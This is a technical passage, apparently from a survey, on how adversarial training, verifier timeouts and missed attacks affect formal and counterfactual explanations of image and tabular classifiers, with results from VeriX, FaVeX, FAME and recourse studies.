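| 140 pixels | 215 pixels | 40% |
| 177 pixels | 177 pixels | 28% |
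| 225 pixels | 128 pixels | none |

The third row can be right only if the images that became ε-robust previously had much longer explanations than the images that stayed fragile. This seems unlikely, because images that are hard to attack in one network tend to be hard to attack in another, and more pixels can usually be free in such images. The paired fall is therefore probably at least as large as the published 28%. In the middle row, the 145 emptied explanations account for almost four fifths of the total fall in pixels.

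A paired comparison covers only images that remain fragile after training, which may be unusual or badly written digits. Describing the effect on the whole sample also requires the number of emptied explanations.

### Relevant pixels or lower sensitivity?

Even a large paired fall in explanation length wouldn't confirm Wu and colleagues' interpretation. In the earlier linear examples, it was safe to free a set of pixels B if ε times the sum of their absolute weights $|w_i|$ was less than the logit margin. If training halves every weight and leaves the margin unchanged, the effect is the same as halving ε, so more pixels can be free and the explanation gets shorter. But the pixels still matter in the same proportions, so the classifier hasn't learned anything about which ones are relevant.

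To separate the two effects, a researcher could give each image a budget of r times its own critical ε, with r greater than 1. The critical ε of a linear classifier is the margin divided by the sum of all the absolute weights, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in B} |w_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |w_i|} < \frac{1}{r}$$

The margin and the scale of the weights cancel out. What remains is how unevenly the classifier spreads its weight over the pixels.

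For example, if r = 1.5, the free pixels can carry just under two thirds of the total weight. If all 784 pixels have equal weight, 522 of them can be free and the explanation contains the other 262. If instead 100 pixels each have five times the weight of the others, the smallest explanation contains 79 pixels. Here the shorter explanation does show that the classifier relies mainly on fewer pixels.

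Relative budgets also prevent empty explanations, because r is greater than 1 and so every image has an adversarial example within its budget. Their drawbacks are that the verifier must first find each image's critical ε and that the guarantee covers a larger region for some images than for others. In a deep network the slopes change across the ball, so the scale would cancel only approximately. Wu and colleagues used the same fixed budget for both networks, so their comparison can't distinguish a network that relies on fewer pixels from one that is less sensitive to all of them.

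The measured effect of adversarial training also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free the pixels. Durand tested four orders on CIFAR10 at a budget of 4/255. When pixels were ranked by the coefficients of a linear approximation of the network, the verifier freed 20 on average after ordinary training and 112 after adversarial training. When they were ranked by interval bounds, it freed 37 and 110. The apparent benefit of adversarial training is larger with the linear approximation, partly because that ranking works poorly on the ordinary network. Durand attributes the benefit to robust networks' tighter bounds and more meaningful gradients, which make the ranking more accurate.

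### Is a smaller explanation a better one?

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) attributes the preference for small sufficient sets to the common belief that they are easier to interpret because they contain less information. Wu and colleagues use size as a proxy for quality but acknowledge there is no consensus on whether it is the right measure. They suggest human assessment as an alternative.

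The case for small explanations is strongest when the network, input and budget stay the same, because a shorter explanation then lets more features vary under the same guarantee. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a better pixel order cut the explanation for a 30 mph traffic sign from 276 pixels to 117. The shorter explanation lies almost entirely on the number "30", while the longer one is scattered over the background. Only the explanation method changed, so the improvement can be attributed to it.

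Adversarial training changes the network, so the shorter explanation describes a different function. The 177-pixel explanation of the original network and the 128-pixel explanation of the adversarially trained one may both be correct, and neither explains its network better than the other.

Preferring the smallest explanation also makes the empty set the best possible result, although it contains no pixels. An empty explanation does suggest that the prediction is right. Given the adversarially trained network's accuracy and its ε-robust shares on original images, more than 99% of its predictions with empty explanations should be correct. But someone who wants to know why the network read a digit as a "2" learns very little from an empty explanation.

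Explanation size can also help detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues combined it with the network's confidence to separate correct predictions from errors, and reached 82% accuracy on a balanced set of MNIST images. Size alone worked well for detecting photographs and traffic signs given to a digit classifier. Adversarial training shifts the whole distribution of sizes, so anyone using size this way would need to choose a new cut-off afterwards.

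### Changing the budget to avoid empty explanations

A researcher who gets too many empty explanations can reduce their number by raising the evaluation budget, since a larger ball is more likely to contain an adversarial example. This also makes the remaining explanations longer. Durand's results for a CIFAR10 network adversarially trained at 4/255 show both effects.

Durand counts an explanation as non-trivial if the verifier frees at least one pixel and AutoAttack finds an adversarial example, which shows that the explanation can't be empty. When the evaluation budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the number of images with non-trivial explanations rose from 120 to 212 out of 300, and the average number of fixed pixels rose from 790 to 940 out of 1,024. These pixel counts are upper bounds because the verifier is incomplete.

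The budget alone can have a very large effect, as Durand's results after ordinary training show.

| Evaluation budget | Images with non-trivial explanations, out of 300 | Average pixels still fixed, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 40 | 277 |
| 0.5/255 | 82 | 606 |
| 1/255 | 174 | 814 |
| 4/255 | 299 | 1,004 |
| 8/255 | 293 | 1,017 |

With ordinary training, lowering the budget can shorten explanations until they are empty. At 0.25/255, AutoAttack found no adversarial example for most of the images, and the verifier proved that 33 of the explanations were empty. At 8/255, a few images had the opposite problem, and the verifier couldn't free any pixels.

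Raising the budget equally for both networks keeps the comparison fair but may make it uninformative. At 8/255, the ordinary network's explanations cover almost the whole image, and there may be no budget at which both networks' explanations are short but not empty. Reporting explanation sizes and the share of empty explanations at several budgets would at least show how the networks differ without relying on a single budget.

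### Which features do robustness proofs rely on?

An explanation's size doesn't show whether the pixels that matter are on the object or in the background. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) studied this for the proofs that verifiers produce. It compared networks that had ordinary training, adversarial training, certified training, or both adversarial and certified training.

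Their method looks at the neurons in the layer just before the output. For a given ε-ball, the verifier computes an interval [l, u] that contains every value a neuron can take. The logits are weighted sums of these neurons' values. If c is a neuron's weight in the difference between two logits, its influence on the proof is at most

$$|c| \cdot \max(|l|, |u|)$$

The algorithm ranks the neurons by this quantity and tries to discard the lower half. If the verifier can still prove robustness without those neurons, the algorithm leaves them out. Otherwise it permanently keeps the upper half and repeats the process on the lower half. This leaves a small set of neurons that is enough for the proof. To relate each neuron to the image, the method computes how the midpoint of the neuron's interval responds to the amount of change allowed at each pixel.

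Banerjee and colleagues applied this to the first 500 test images of MNIST and CIFAR10. After ordinary training, the most important neuron in a proof responded to parts of the object and to background pixels. After adversarial training, it responded less to the background. After certified training, it ignored most of the background but also some parts of the object. After the combined training, it responded to more of the object and ignored much of the background. Networks trained with larger budgets ignored more of the image. The most important neuron was the same under different verifiers in more than 95% of cases.

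This gives some support to Wu and colleagues' interpretation, because adversarial training changed which pixels the proofs depended on. It also shows that training can make the proofs depend on too few pixels, since certified training discarded some that belonged to the object. However, this is a visual comparison of representative images, with no numerical measure of how much of each map lies on the background.

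It also assumes that background pixels are irrelevant. This is questionable for digits because, as the earlier example of a handwritten "2" showed, the background contains evidence about which digit is written.

A proof's size did not reliably indicate whether it used sensible pixels. On MNIST at a budget of 0.02, proofs needed an average of 2.0 neurons after ordinary training and 6.0 after adversarial training, even though the ordinary network relied more on the background. The architecture may explain part of this difference, because the adversarially trained network had 1,000 neurons in the layer where neurons were counted and the ordinary one had 100. The averages also cover different sets of images, since the verifier succeeded on 459 of the 500 images for the ordinary network and 415 for the adversarially trained one.

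### Requiring robustness on only some features

After ordinary training, a verifier can free few pixels, while adversarial training makes many explanations empty. Durand's Feature Subset Certified Training aims for a result in between by training the network to be robust to changes in the less important pixels while still letting it respond to changes in the others.

The training proceeds as follows.

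1. Train the network for a few epochs, so that it starts to pick up useful features.
2. For each training image, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit and rank the pixels by its absolute value.
3. Select the pixels with the smallest gradients (5% or 20% of the image in the CIFAR10 experiments).
4. For the rest of training, allow perturbations only to the selected pixels.

The selection stays the same after the chosen epoch, which was the tenth. The loss combines an attack with a proved bound. If $z_{\text{adv}}$ is the vector of differences between the correct logit and each logit on an attacked image, and $\underline{z}$ is a proved lower bound on those differences over all allowed perturbations, the loss is

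$$L\Big(-\big[(1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \underline{z}\,\big],\; y\Big)$$

with α = 0.001. Durand used the same loss with every pixel perturbed as a baseline, labelled "certified" in the table. The ordinary network's accuracy was 90.31%.

| Evaluation budget | Training and its budget | Accuracy | Non-trivial explanations, out of 300 | Pixels still fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial, 1/255 | 88.82% | 183 | 912 |
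| 4/255 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 82.67% | 120 | 790 |
| 4/255 | Certified, 0.25/255 | 88.14% | 257 | 783 |
| 4/255 | Certified, 0.5/255 | 87.19% | 224 | 698 |
| 4/255 | Feature subset, 2/255 | 88.87% | 294 | 884 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 82.67% | 212 | 940 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 73.89% | 178 | 894 |
| 8/255 | Certified, 0.5/255 | 87.19% | 299 | 890 |
| 8/255 | Certified, 1/255 | 85.57% | 291 | 824 |
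| 8/255 | Feature subset, 4/255 | 87.64% | 299 | 853 |

Even mild adversarial training at 1/255 left 117 of the 300 images without a known non-trivial explanation at the smaller evaluation budget. Training on a feature subset left only six such images, with about the same accuracy and slightly shorter explanations. Certified training at 0.25/255 gave explanations about 100 pixels shorter than the feature-subset method, but left more images without a non-trivial one.

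The results were better on TinyImageNet, a set of 4,096-pixel photographs in 200 categories. At 8/255, the feature-subset network had non-trivial explanations for 998 of 1,000 images, with an average of 3,412 fixed pixels, the best result on both measures. At 4/255, certified training at 0.5/255 again gave shorter explanations, with 3,292 fixed pixels compared with 3,590. The feature-subset network for the smaller budget was 48.60% accurate, about six percentage points below ordinary training.

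The feature-subset networks' explanations are still long. On both datasets, they kept more than four fifths of the pixels fixed on average, although a stronger verifier might show that some of those are free. Durand tuned the share of perturbed pixels and the starting epoch, and describes the results as preliminary. The method also assumes that pixels with small gradients early in training are less important. It makes the network robust to changes in those pixels, so a later explanation that omits them partly reflects that assumption.

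Whether the method solves a real problem depends on what the network is for. More than half of the explanations for the adversarially trained MNIST network in Wu and colleagues' experiment were empty, which Durand describes as poor formal explainability. But those explanations were empty because no small change to the image could cause an error. In a safety-critical system, it would be unwise to give up that protection to obtain a non-empty explanation. Computing the explanation at a larger budget would keep the protection and still identify some pixels, if the verifier can handle the larger budget. Feature-subset training is more attractive if full robustness is unachievable anyway or would reduce accuracy too much.

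### Training the network to select its own explanation

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, make the explanation an output of the network. Besides its prediction, the network produces a score between 0 and 1 for every feature, and the features with scores above a threshold form the explanation. The network then processes the input a second time with the remaining features changed. Training minimises

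$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \xi L_{\text{cardinality}}$$

where the second term penalises a different prediction on the changed input, and the third is the sum of the feature scores, which favours small explanations.

The remaining features can take fixed baseline values or random ones, or PGD can search for the most damaging values within a budget. Using PGD is a form of adversarial training in which the network selects the features that the attack cannot change. This selection can change throughout training, whereas Durand's method fixes it after a few epochs.

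One reason to train a network to produce its own explanation is that the smallest explanation is extremely hard to compute afterwards. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set within an ε-ball belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP-complete ones, and that even approximating its size closely is hard. A trained network produces an explanation in a single pass.

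This saves time but loses the guarantee, so a set of features that passed every PGD attack in training may still not be sufficient. A verifier could check afterwards that the set is sufficient with one search, but checking that it is minimal would take more. The loss also does not penalise empty explanations. If the network became ε-robust around an input, selecting no features would minimise the cardinality term without reducing faithfulness.

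Bassan and colleagues report that their self-explaining networks give concise, faithful explanations and predict about as well as ordinary networks. They compare these explanations with those from methods applied to networks after ordinary training, so both the network and the explanation method differ. Running those methods on the self-explaining networks would show how much of the improvement comes from networks that are easier to explain.

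## How do missed adversarial examples and timeouts distort formal explanations?

If the deletion algorithm relies on an attack that misses an adversarial example, it frees a feature it should have kept, which makes the formal explanation unsound. If it relies on a verifier that times out, it keeps the feature, so the explanation remains sound but may be larger than necessary.

Both errors can occur on the earlier linear classifier with weights 3, 2 and 1, a logit margin of 0.45 and a budget of 0.1. Its correct explanations are {1} and {2}. Suppose the algorithm tests the features in the order 1, 2, 3, and an attack misses the adversarial example that exists when features 1 and 2 are both free. The algorithm then frees feature 2, finds an adversarial example when it tests feature 3, and keeps that feature. The result, {3}, does not guarantee the prediction, and feature 3 is in neither correct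 explanation. If the order is instead 3, 2, 1 and a verifier times out on feature 3, the algorithm keeps feature 3, frees feature 2 and keeps feature 1. The result, {1, 3}, is sufficient but includes feature 3 unnecessarily.

If an attack keeps missing adversarial examples, the explanation ends up too small. But a single miss can also leave unnecessary features in the explanation. After the miss, the free features already allow an adversarial example, so one exists in every later search. If the attack succeeds in all of those searches, the algorithm keeps every remaining feature. The size of an explanation therefore doesn't show whether the attack missed an adversarial example.

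One verifier search with all the released features free can detect whether any were released wrongly. If it finds an adversarial example, a binary search over the order of release can locate the first wrongly released feature, which takes about ten more searches for 600 released pixels. This works only if the verifier can reach a definite answer in those searches, and someone with such a verifier had less reason to use an attack instead.

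### How small miss rates add up

When the algorithm tests one feature at a time and makes no mistakes, it keeps a feature exactly when an adversarial example exists. An explanation of k features therefore requires k successful searches. If an attack misses each adversarial example with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong release is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attack misses 1% of adversarial examples, and misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the attack could miss only about one adversarial example in 2,000.

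Adversarial training can change both the explanation size and the miss rate. In the MNIST experiment described earlier, the average non-empty explanation shrank from 177 pixels to 128. At a constant miss rate of 1%, the chance of a wrong release for explanations of these sizes would fall from 83% to 72%. But if adversarial examples were harder to find for the adversarially trained network and the miss rate doubled to 2%, the chance would rise to 92%.

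The misses are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive searches on an image use the same network and starting image, and their free features differ by only one or a few. If a zero gradient stops one search, it will probably stop the next. In the extreme case, the attack misses everything on 1% of images and nothing on the rest. The average miss rate is still 1%, but only 1% of explanations are unsound, instead of the 63% expected with independent misses. Those explanations are badly wrong, however, because the algorithm frees every feature.

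The miss rate may also be higher than in tests that attack whole images. Each search that should succeed starts from a set of features that can vary without changing the prediction, then lets one more vary. Any adversarial example must change that new feature, and it may exist only in a small part of the search region. An ordinary attack on the same image can change all the features at once, so it usually has far more adversarial examples to find.

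### Explanations checked by sampling

Anchors and SIS are older methods that look for a set of features sufficient to keep the prediction, but they check sufficiency by sampling inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) tested whether the resulting sets were sufficient within a perturbation budget, using 100 images from each dataset.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
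| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, compared with 122 seconds for the fastest verified method in the study. It is designed to find sets that are sufficient with high probability on sampled inputs, so it can do that and still fail this test. The results show that a successful sampling check is weak evidence about the worst case.

In *VeriX*, Wu and colleagues showed that whether an explanation appears robust depends on how many changes to the image are tried. They kept the pixels in each Anchors explanation fixed and replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images from the dataset. On MNIST, 85% of explanations survived 10 replacements, 52% survived 100 and 37% survived 1,000. On traffic signs, the share fell from 72% to 15%. These replacements change pixels by much more than VeriX's guarantee covers, so the figures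 don't compare Anchors and VeriX on the same task.

### What timeouts add

Wu and colleagues also measured the opposite error by replacing their complete verifier with a faster, incomplete one. The algorithm kept a pixel in the explanation whenever the incomplete verifier was undecided. On MNIST at a budget of 5%, the average explanation grew from 180.6 pixels to 330.8, while the average time fell from 175 seconds to 106. On traffic signs at a budget of 0.5%, the average explanation grew only from 357.0 pixels to 385.2, because the incomplete verifier's bounds were often tight enough at the smaller budget. Each comparison used the same networks and pixel order, so the extra pixels came from the weaker verifier.

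A time limit on the whole computation has a similar effect, because every pixel the algorithm hasn't tested stays in the explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the time by running the searches on a smaller network. It merges neurons that behave alike and replaces their exact outputs with intervals wide enough to cover the error. A proof on the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the method runs the candidate adversarial example through the original network. If that network still predicts the original class, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

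With enough time, this method and the standard one return the same explanation. With equal time limits, their average explanations differed greatly.

| Dataset | Time limit | Standard method | Smaller networks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 seconds | 408.7 pixels | 204.4 pixels |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 seconds | 448.7 pixels | 308.2 pixels |
| GTSRB | 10,000 seconds | 502.4 pixels | 230.6 pixels |

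An explanation can therefore halve in size even if the network and what its prediction depends on stay the same. If adversarial training makes a network easier or harder to verify, part of any change in explanation size may come from the verifier.

### FaVeX and undecided features

A standard formal explanation mixes features that have a known adversarial example with features on which the verifier gave up. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, separate them. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts features into three sets:

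- Invariants: the verifier proved that these can be free.
- Counterfactuals: the verifier found an adversarial example when it freed the feature.
- Unknowns: the verifier reached no decision.

The explanation is the union of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. De Palma and colleagues call it verifier-optimal because it depends on what a particular verifier can decide. With a complete verifier there are no unknowns, so the explanation is a minimal formal explanation.

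Under the new definition, FaVeX also leaves an undecided feature free in later searches, whereas the standard algorithm keeps it fixed. Those searches can therefore change more features, which makes them more likely to find an adversarial example when FaVeX frees the next feature.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small classifier with nine features. Under the standard definition, the verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can be free, finds an adversarial example for feature 6, times out on 7, proves that 8 can be free, and times out on 9. The explanation is {6, 7, 9}. Under the new definition, feature 7 stays free after the timeout, and the verifier then finds adversarial examples for 8 and 9. The explanation grows to {6, 7, 8, 9}, with 6, 8 and 9 marked as counterfactuals and 7 as unknown.

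FaVeX also adds a restricted search, which starts from the previous search's near miss.

1. Take the point z from the previous search that came closest to changing the prediction.
2. Free the next feature, and hold all the others at their values in z.
3. Run 128 short PGD searches in parallel over the new feature alone, starting from both ends of its allowed range and from random values in between.

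The restricted search runs only if an ordinary 10-step PGD attack has failed. If the restricted search also fails, the verifier attempts its usual proof. Missing an adversarial example therefore can't free a feature by itself, and any adversarial example the search finds is reliable because the network's output confirms it.

To save time, FaVeX also tests features in batches until it first fails to free a single feature, then tests the rest one by one. It can also reuse the case splits from one proof in the next. On small fully connected networks, where the verifier could settle nearly every search, these changes made FaVeX up to 16 times faster than binary search without changing the size of the explanations.

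### Results on certifiably trained networks

De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions on convolutional networks with certified training. For both definitions, they used FaVeX with a limit of 60 seconds per search. CNN-3 has three layers and about 25,000 ReLU units, and CNN-7 has seven layers and about 230,000. The table shows averages over the first 10 test images for CNN-3 and the first three for CNN-7.

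| Network, data and budget | Definition | Pixels in explanation | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | Standard | 247.80 | 0 | 247.80 | 45 |
| | Verifier-optimal | 254.70 | 160.30 | 94.40 | 10 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR10, 8/255 | Standard | 461.00 | 0 | 461.00 | 150 |
| | Verifier-optimal | 462.10 | 210.40 | 251.70 | 19 |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | Standard | 452.00 | 0 | 452.00 | 239 |
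| | Verifier-optimal | 456.66 | 207.33 | 249.33 | 74 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR10, 16/255 | Standard | 730.67 | 0 | 730.67 | 425 |
| | Verifier-optimal | 733.33 | 467.00 | 266.33 | 109 |

None of the pixels in the standard explanations had a known adversarial example, so the results gave no evidence that any of them was necessary. Under the new definition, the explanations were less than 3% larger, and between 45% and 64% of their pixels had a known adversarial example. Computing them took between an eighth and a third as long, since a search can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example.

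Most of the new counterfactuals came from leaving the unknowns free. On MNIST with CNN-3, even testing features one at a time without the restricted search gave 129.1 counterfactuals. Adding the restricted search to the binary search version raised the count from 135.2 to 157.7 on CNN-3 and from 151.3 to 196.3 on CNN-7. On CIFAR10, the restricted search added only one or two.

The samples are too small for precise averages, particularly for CNN-7, where one unusual image makes up a third of the sample. But the standard definition yielded no counterfactuals in any of the four settings, while the new one yielded more than 150 in each. The choice of images is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

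Some of the counterfactuals in the table may not be needed in the explanation. If the invariants and unknowns could all be free together, the counterfactuals alone would be a minimal explanation, and the average for CNN-3 on MNIST would be 160 pixels instead of 255. The verifier couldn't establish this. An adversarial example that changes only invariants and unknowns may already exist, and it would still count whichever feature the algorithm frees next, so the algorithm could mark that feature as a counterfactual even if it isn't needed. In the nine-feature example, feature 8 is a counterfactual even though the standard run proved that it could be free together with features 1 to 5.

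De Palma and colleagues argue that the counterfactuals are still more informative than the unknowns, and point to a recognisable change from one digit to another in one MNIST image. This seems a reasonable way to rank pixels, but the guarantee requires holding both the counterfactuals and the unknowns fixed, so it doesn't cover a display that shows only the counterfactuals.

### How training changes which searches fail

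After ordinary training, adversarial examples are usually easy to find, and proofs become difficult once more than a few pixels are free to vary. Certified training tightens the verifier's bounds, so proofs are easier and adversarial examples are rarer. Adversarial training also makes adversarial examples rarer, but may not tighten the bounds enough for a proof. This can leave many searches undecided, as in Bosman and colleagues' experiment, where timeouts increased.

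Some of the verifier's unknown results probably also come from the choice of perturbation budget. De Palma and colleagues used networks with certified training at 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR10, but computed explanations at 0.25 on MNIST and either 8/255 or 16/255 on CIFAR10. The larger budgets make empty explanations less likely, but they also fall outside the region where training had tightened the verifier's bounds. The study doesn't compare these networks with ordinarily or adversarially trained versions, and it leaves the interaction between training and explanations to future work.

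Missed adversarial examples and timeouts can bias a comparison of explanation sizes before and after adversarial training in opposite directions. Suppose the correct explanation of a 784-pixel image shrinks from 180 pixels to 130. With invented error rates, and ignoring how each error affects later searches, the measured sizes would be as follows.

| Search used | Before training | After training | Measured fall |
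|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 180 | 130 | 28% |
| Verifier undecided on 2% of removable pixels before and 10% after | 192 | 195 | none |
| Attack misses 1% of needed pixels before and 10% after | 178 | 117 | 34% |

Verifier timeouts make the improvement look smaller than it is, and adversarial examples that the attack misses make it look larger. A study could reveal the effect of timeouts by reporting how many pixels in each explanation have a known adversarial example and how many are undecided. These counts would not reveal the attack's misses, because the affected pixels have already been removed from the explanation.

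### FAME and proofs for many pixels at once

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use cheap bounds to free many pixels without testing them in a fixed order. For the predicted class c and each other class i, the method computes a linear upper bound on $f_i - f_c$ over the allowed inputs. Let $b_i$ be the value of this bound at the original image and $a_{ij}$ the most that pixel j can add to it within the budget. Freeing a set of pixels A is safe if

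$$b_i + \sum_{j\in A} a_{ij} < 0 \quad\text{for every } i \ne c$$

This is similar to the earlier linear example, with one inequality for each rival class. The sum accounts for the pixels' combined effect. Testing each pixel separately would miss this effect, because two pixels may each be safe to free alone but not together. To choose a large set, FAME divides each pixel's $a_{ij}$ by the starting margin $-b_i$ for each rival class and uses the largest result as the pixel's score. It then goes through the pixels from the lowest score to the highest and adds each one that keeps all the inequalities true.

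Bounds that allow every pixel to vary are often too loose to prove anything, so FAME computes bounds that allow at most m pixels to vary, and frees no more than m at a time. It then recomputes the bounds with those pixels free and up to m others allowed to vary, repeating until it can free no more. On a convolutional MNIST network, this repetition reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122.

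FAME uses attacks only to identify pixels that it must keep. If freeing one more pixel leads to an adversarial example, that pixel has to stay fixed, and many such tests can run in parallel. If the attack misses an adversarial example, an exact verifier then checks the pixel, so the explanation stays sound.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, the binary search method from Wu and colleagues' later paper, on up to 100 images per dataset, excluding ε-robust images. The table gives the average number of pixels in each explanation and the average time in seconds to compute it.

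| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9 s) | 225.1 (8.8 s) | 224.4 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 122.1 (5.6 s) | 113.5 (33.8 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 332.7 (5.3 s) | 332.7 (9.3 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 322.4 (7.4 s) | 322.4 (138.1 s) |

FAME alone was faster in every case, and its explanations were smaller for three of the four networks. They can be smaller than VeriX+'s minimal explanations because a minimal explanation isn't always the smallest. Explanations for the fully connected traffic sign network became 6% larger, although the paper claims consistently smaller explanations. A single round of FAME had given only 243 pixels for that network, so repeating the process made the result worse.

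The hardest test used a small residual network for CIFAR10, adversarially trained and evaluated at a budget of 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes per image. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, although its later steps should free more pixels. They don't explain the difference, which may come from averaging over different images. Depending on which figure is right, the average explanation fixes 548 or 783 pixels, and without an exact verifier there is no way to tell how many of them are necessary for the prediction.

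## What happens to counterfactual explanations when adversarial examples are harder to find?

Adversarial training makes counterfactual explanations harder to find, because the nearest input with a different prediction is usually further from the original input. The counterfactuals a search finds may look more like real members of the other class, although the evidence for this is less consistent for tabular data (one column per feature, such as age or income) than for images.

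### The shared optimisation problem

A widely used counterfactual method, SCFE, looks for the input x′ that minimises

$$(f(x')-s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x,x')$$

where f is the network's score for the desired outcome, s is a target score, d is a distance and λ sets how much the distance counts. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

$$c\,\ell(x') + d(x,x')$$

where ℓ is a loss that reaches zero once the attack succeeds. Both look for a small change that alters the prediction. DeepFool, another attack, takes repeated steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

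Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods' solutions for a linear score with weights w. SCFE changes the input by

$$\delta = \frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

If s is the score at the decision boundary and λ shrinks to zero, this is exactly DeepFool's step. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves in the same direction, by a distance that depends on c. (The paper gives a nonzero λ for the match, but in this formula that value leaves the score short of s.)

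They compared the methods on neural networks using two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Adult contains census records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, and COMPAS contains records of defendants for bail decisions. They let every feature change, ranked the features by how each method changed them, and correlated the rankings. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and NAE, an attack, both search through a generative model, which is a network trained to produce realistic data.

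| Attack | SCFE, COMPAS | SCFE, Adult | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A counterfactual method agreed more closely with an attack that searched in the same way than with one that searched differently, even though both attacks had the same purpose. Whether a method used a generative model made more difference than whether its result was meant as an explanation or an attack.

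### Where the two differ

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) calls a counterfactual plausible if it is consistent with real data from the target class, and actionable if it respects limits on what a person can change. For example, an actionable counterfactual can't require a loan applicant to become younger. An adversarial attack doesn't have to meet either condition.

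A useful counterfactual is often sparse as well, because advice to change one feature is easier to follow than advice to change twenty. Growing Spheres, which samples random points at increasing distances, therefore adds a penalty for each feature that changes. For the earlier linear classifier with weights 3, 2 and 1 and a margin of 0.45, the shortest change to the boundary alters all three features and has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.120. Changing only the first feature takes 0.15. (The contrastive explanations that Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) compute in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* name only the features to change, while a counterfactual also gives their new values.)

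The most important difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is whether the true class changes. A "2" with faint noise added is still a "2", even if the network now predicts "7". Altmeyer and colleagues cite Freiesleben's definition of adversarial examples as only those counterfactuals that the network misclassifies. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) also treats the procedures for finding them as formally equivalent and distinguishes them by what the changes mean.

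For tabular data, the true class is harder to judge by looking. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, give the example of a borrower who is refused a loan, follows a suggested plan and then gets the loan. If the plan hasn't made repayment more likely, both the borrower and the lender are worse off. A counterfactual that requires only small changes is therefore not always a good one, and adversarial training may remove some that people shouldn't follow.

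### Why searches fail more often

The second linear classifier from earlier, with weights 2, 1 and 0.5 and a margin of 0.4, represented a more robust network. Its nearest counterfactual is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.175, compared with 0.120 for the first classifier. A search limited to a distance of 0.15 therefore finds a counterfactual only for the first classifier.

A search can also fail without an explicit limit on distance. The counterfactual from SCFE's formula closes only a fraction $\|w\|_2^2/(\lambda+\|w\|_2^2)$ of the gap to the target score. With λ = 1, it closes 93% of the gap for the first classifier and 84% for the second, because the second has smaller weights. A search normally adjusts λ until the prediction changes, but it may run out of attempts first, so using the same settings for both networks makes the search harder on the more robust one.

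### The cost and validity of recourse

Recourse means the changes a person would have to make to get a different decision. Its cost is usually the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and its validity is the share of searches that produce the desired decision. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured both on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with seven adversarial budgets from 0.02 to 0.3, and an ordinary version of each. They then searched for counterfactuals with SCFE, C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and a method designed to give robust recourse.

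As the training budget increased, cost rose and validity fell, reaching zero on average at budgets above 0.2. For neural networks trained on Adult with a budget of 0.3, making the network deeper or wider barely changed cost or validity. The evidence that cost rises comes from these experiments, since the theorems on cost only limit how much the two models' costs can differ and don't establish which is higher.

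Recourse may exist even when validity is zero. Unless a model refuses everyone, some input gets the desired decision, and an unlimited search could reach it. Krishna and colleagues measured validity "under resource constraints" but don't state the limit, so it's unclear how much further the searches needed to go. The budgets may also be large for this kind of data. If the features run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 lets every feature move by a fifth of its range at once, which could turn one applicant into a quite different one.

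### Letting the training budget vary

Hardy and colleagues point out that if an input is ε-robust, no recourse can require a change smaller than ε. Training with a fixed perturbation budget pushes the decision boundary away from everyone, including people who would otherwise have needed only a small change. They tested two alternatives that adapt to each training example. Instance-adaptive training raises an example's budget after an attack fails and lowers it after one succeeds. Max-margin training (MMA) pushes the boundary away from correctly classified examples, but only up to a set distance.

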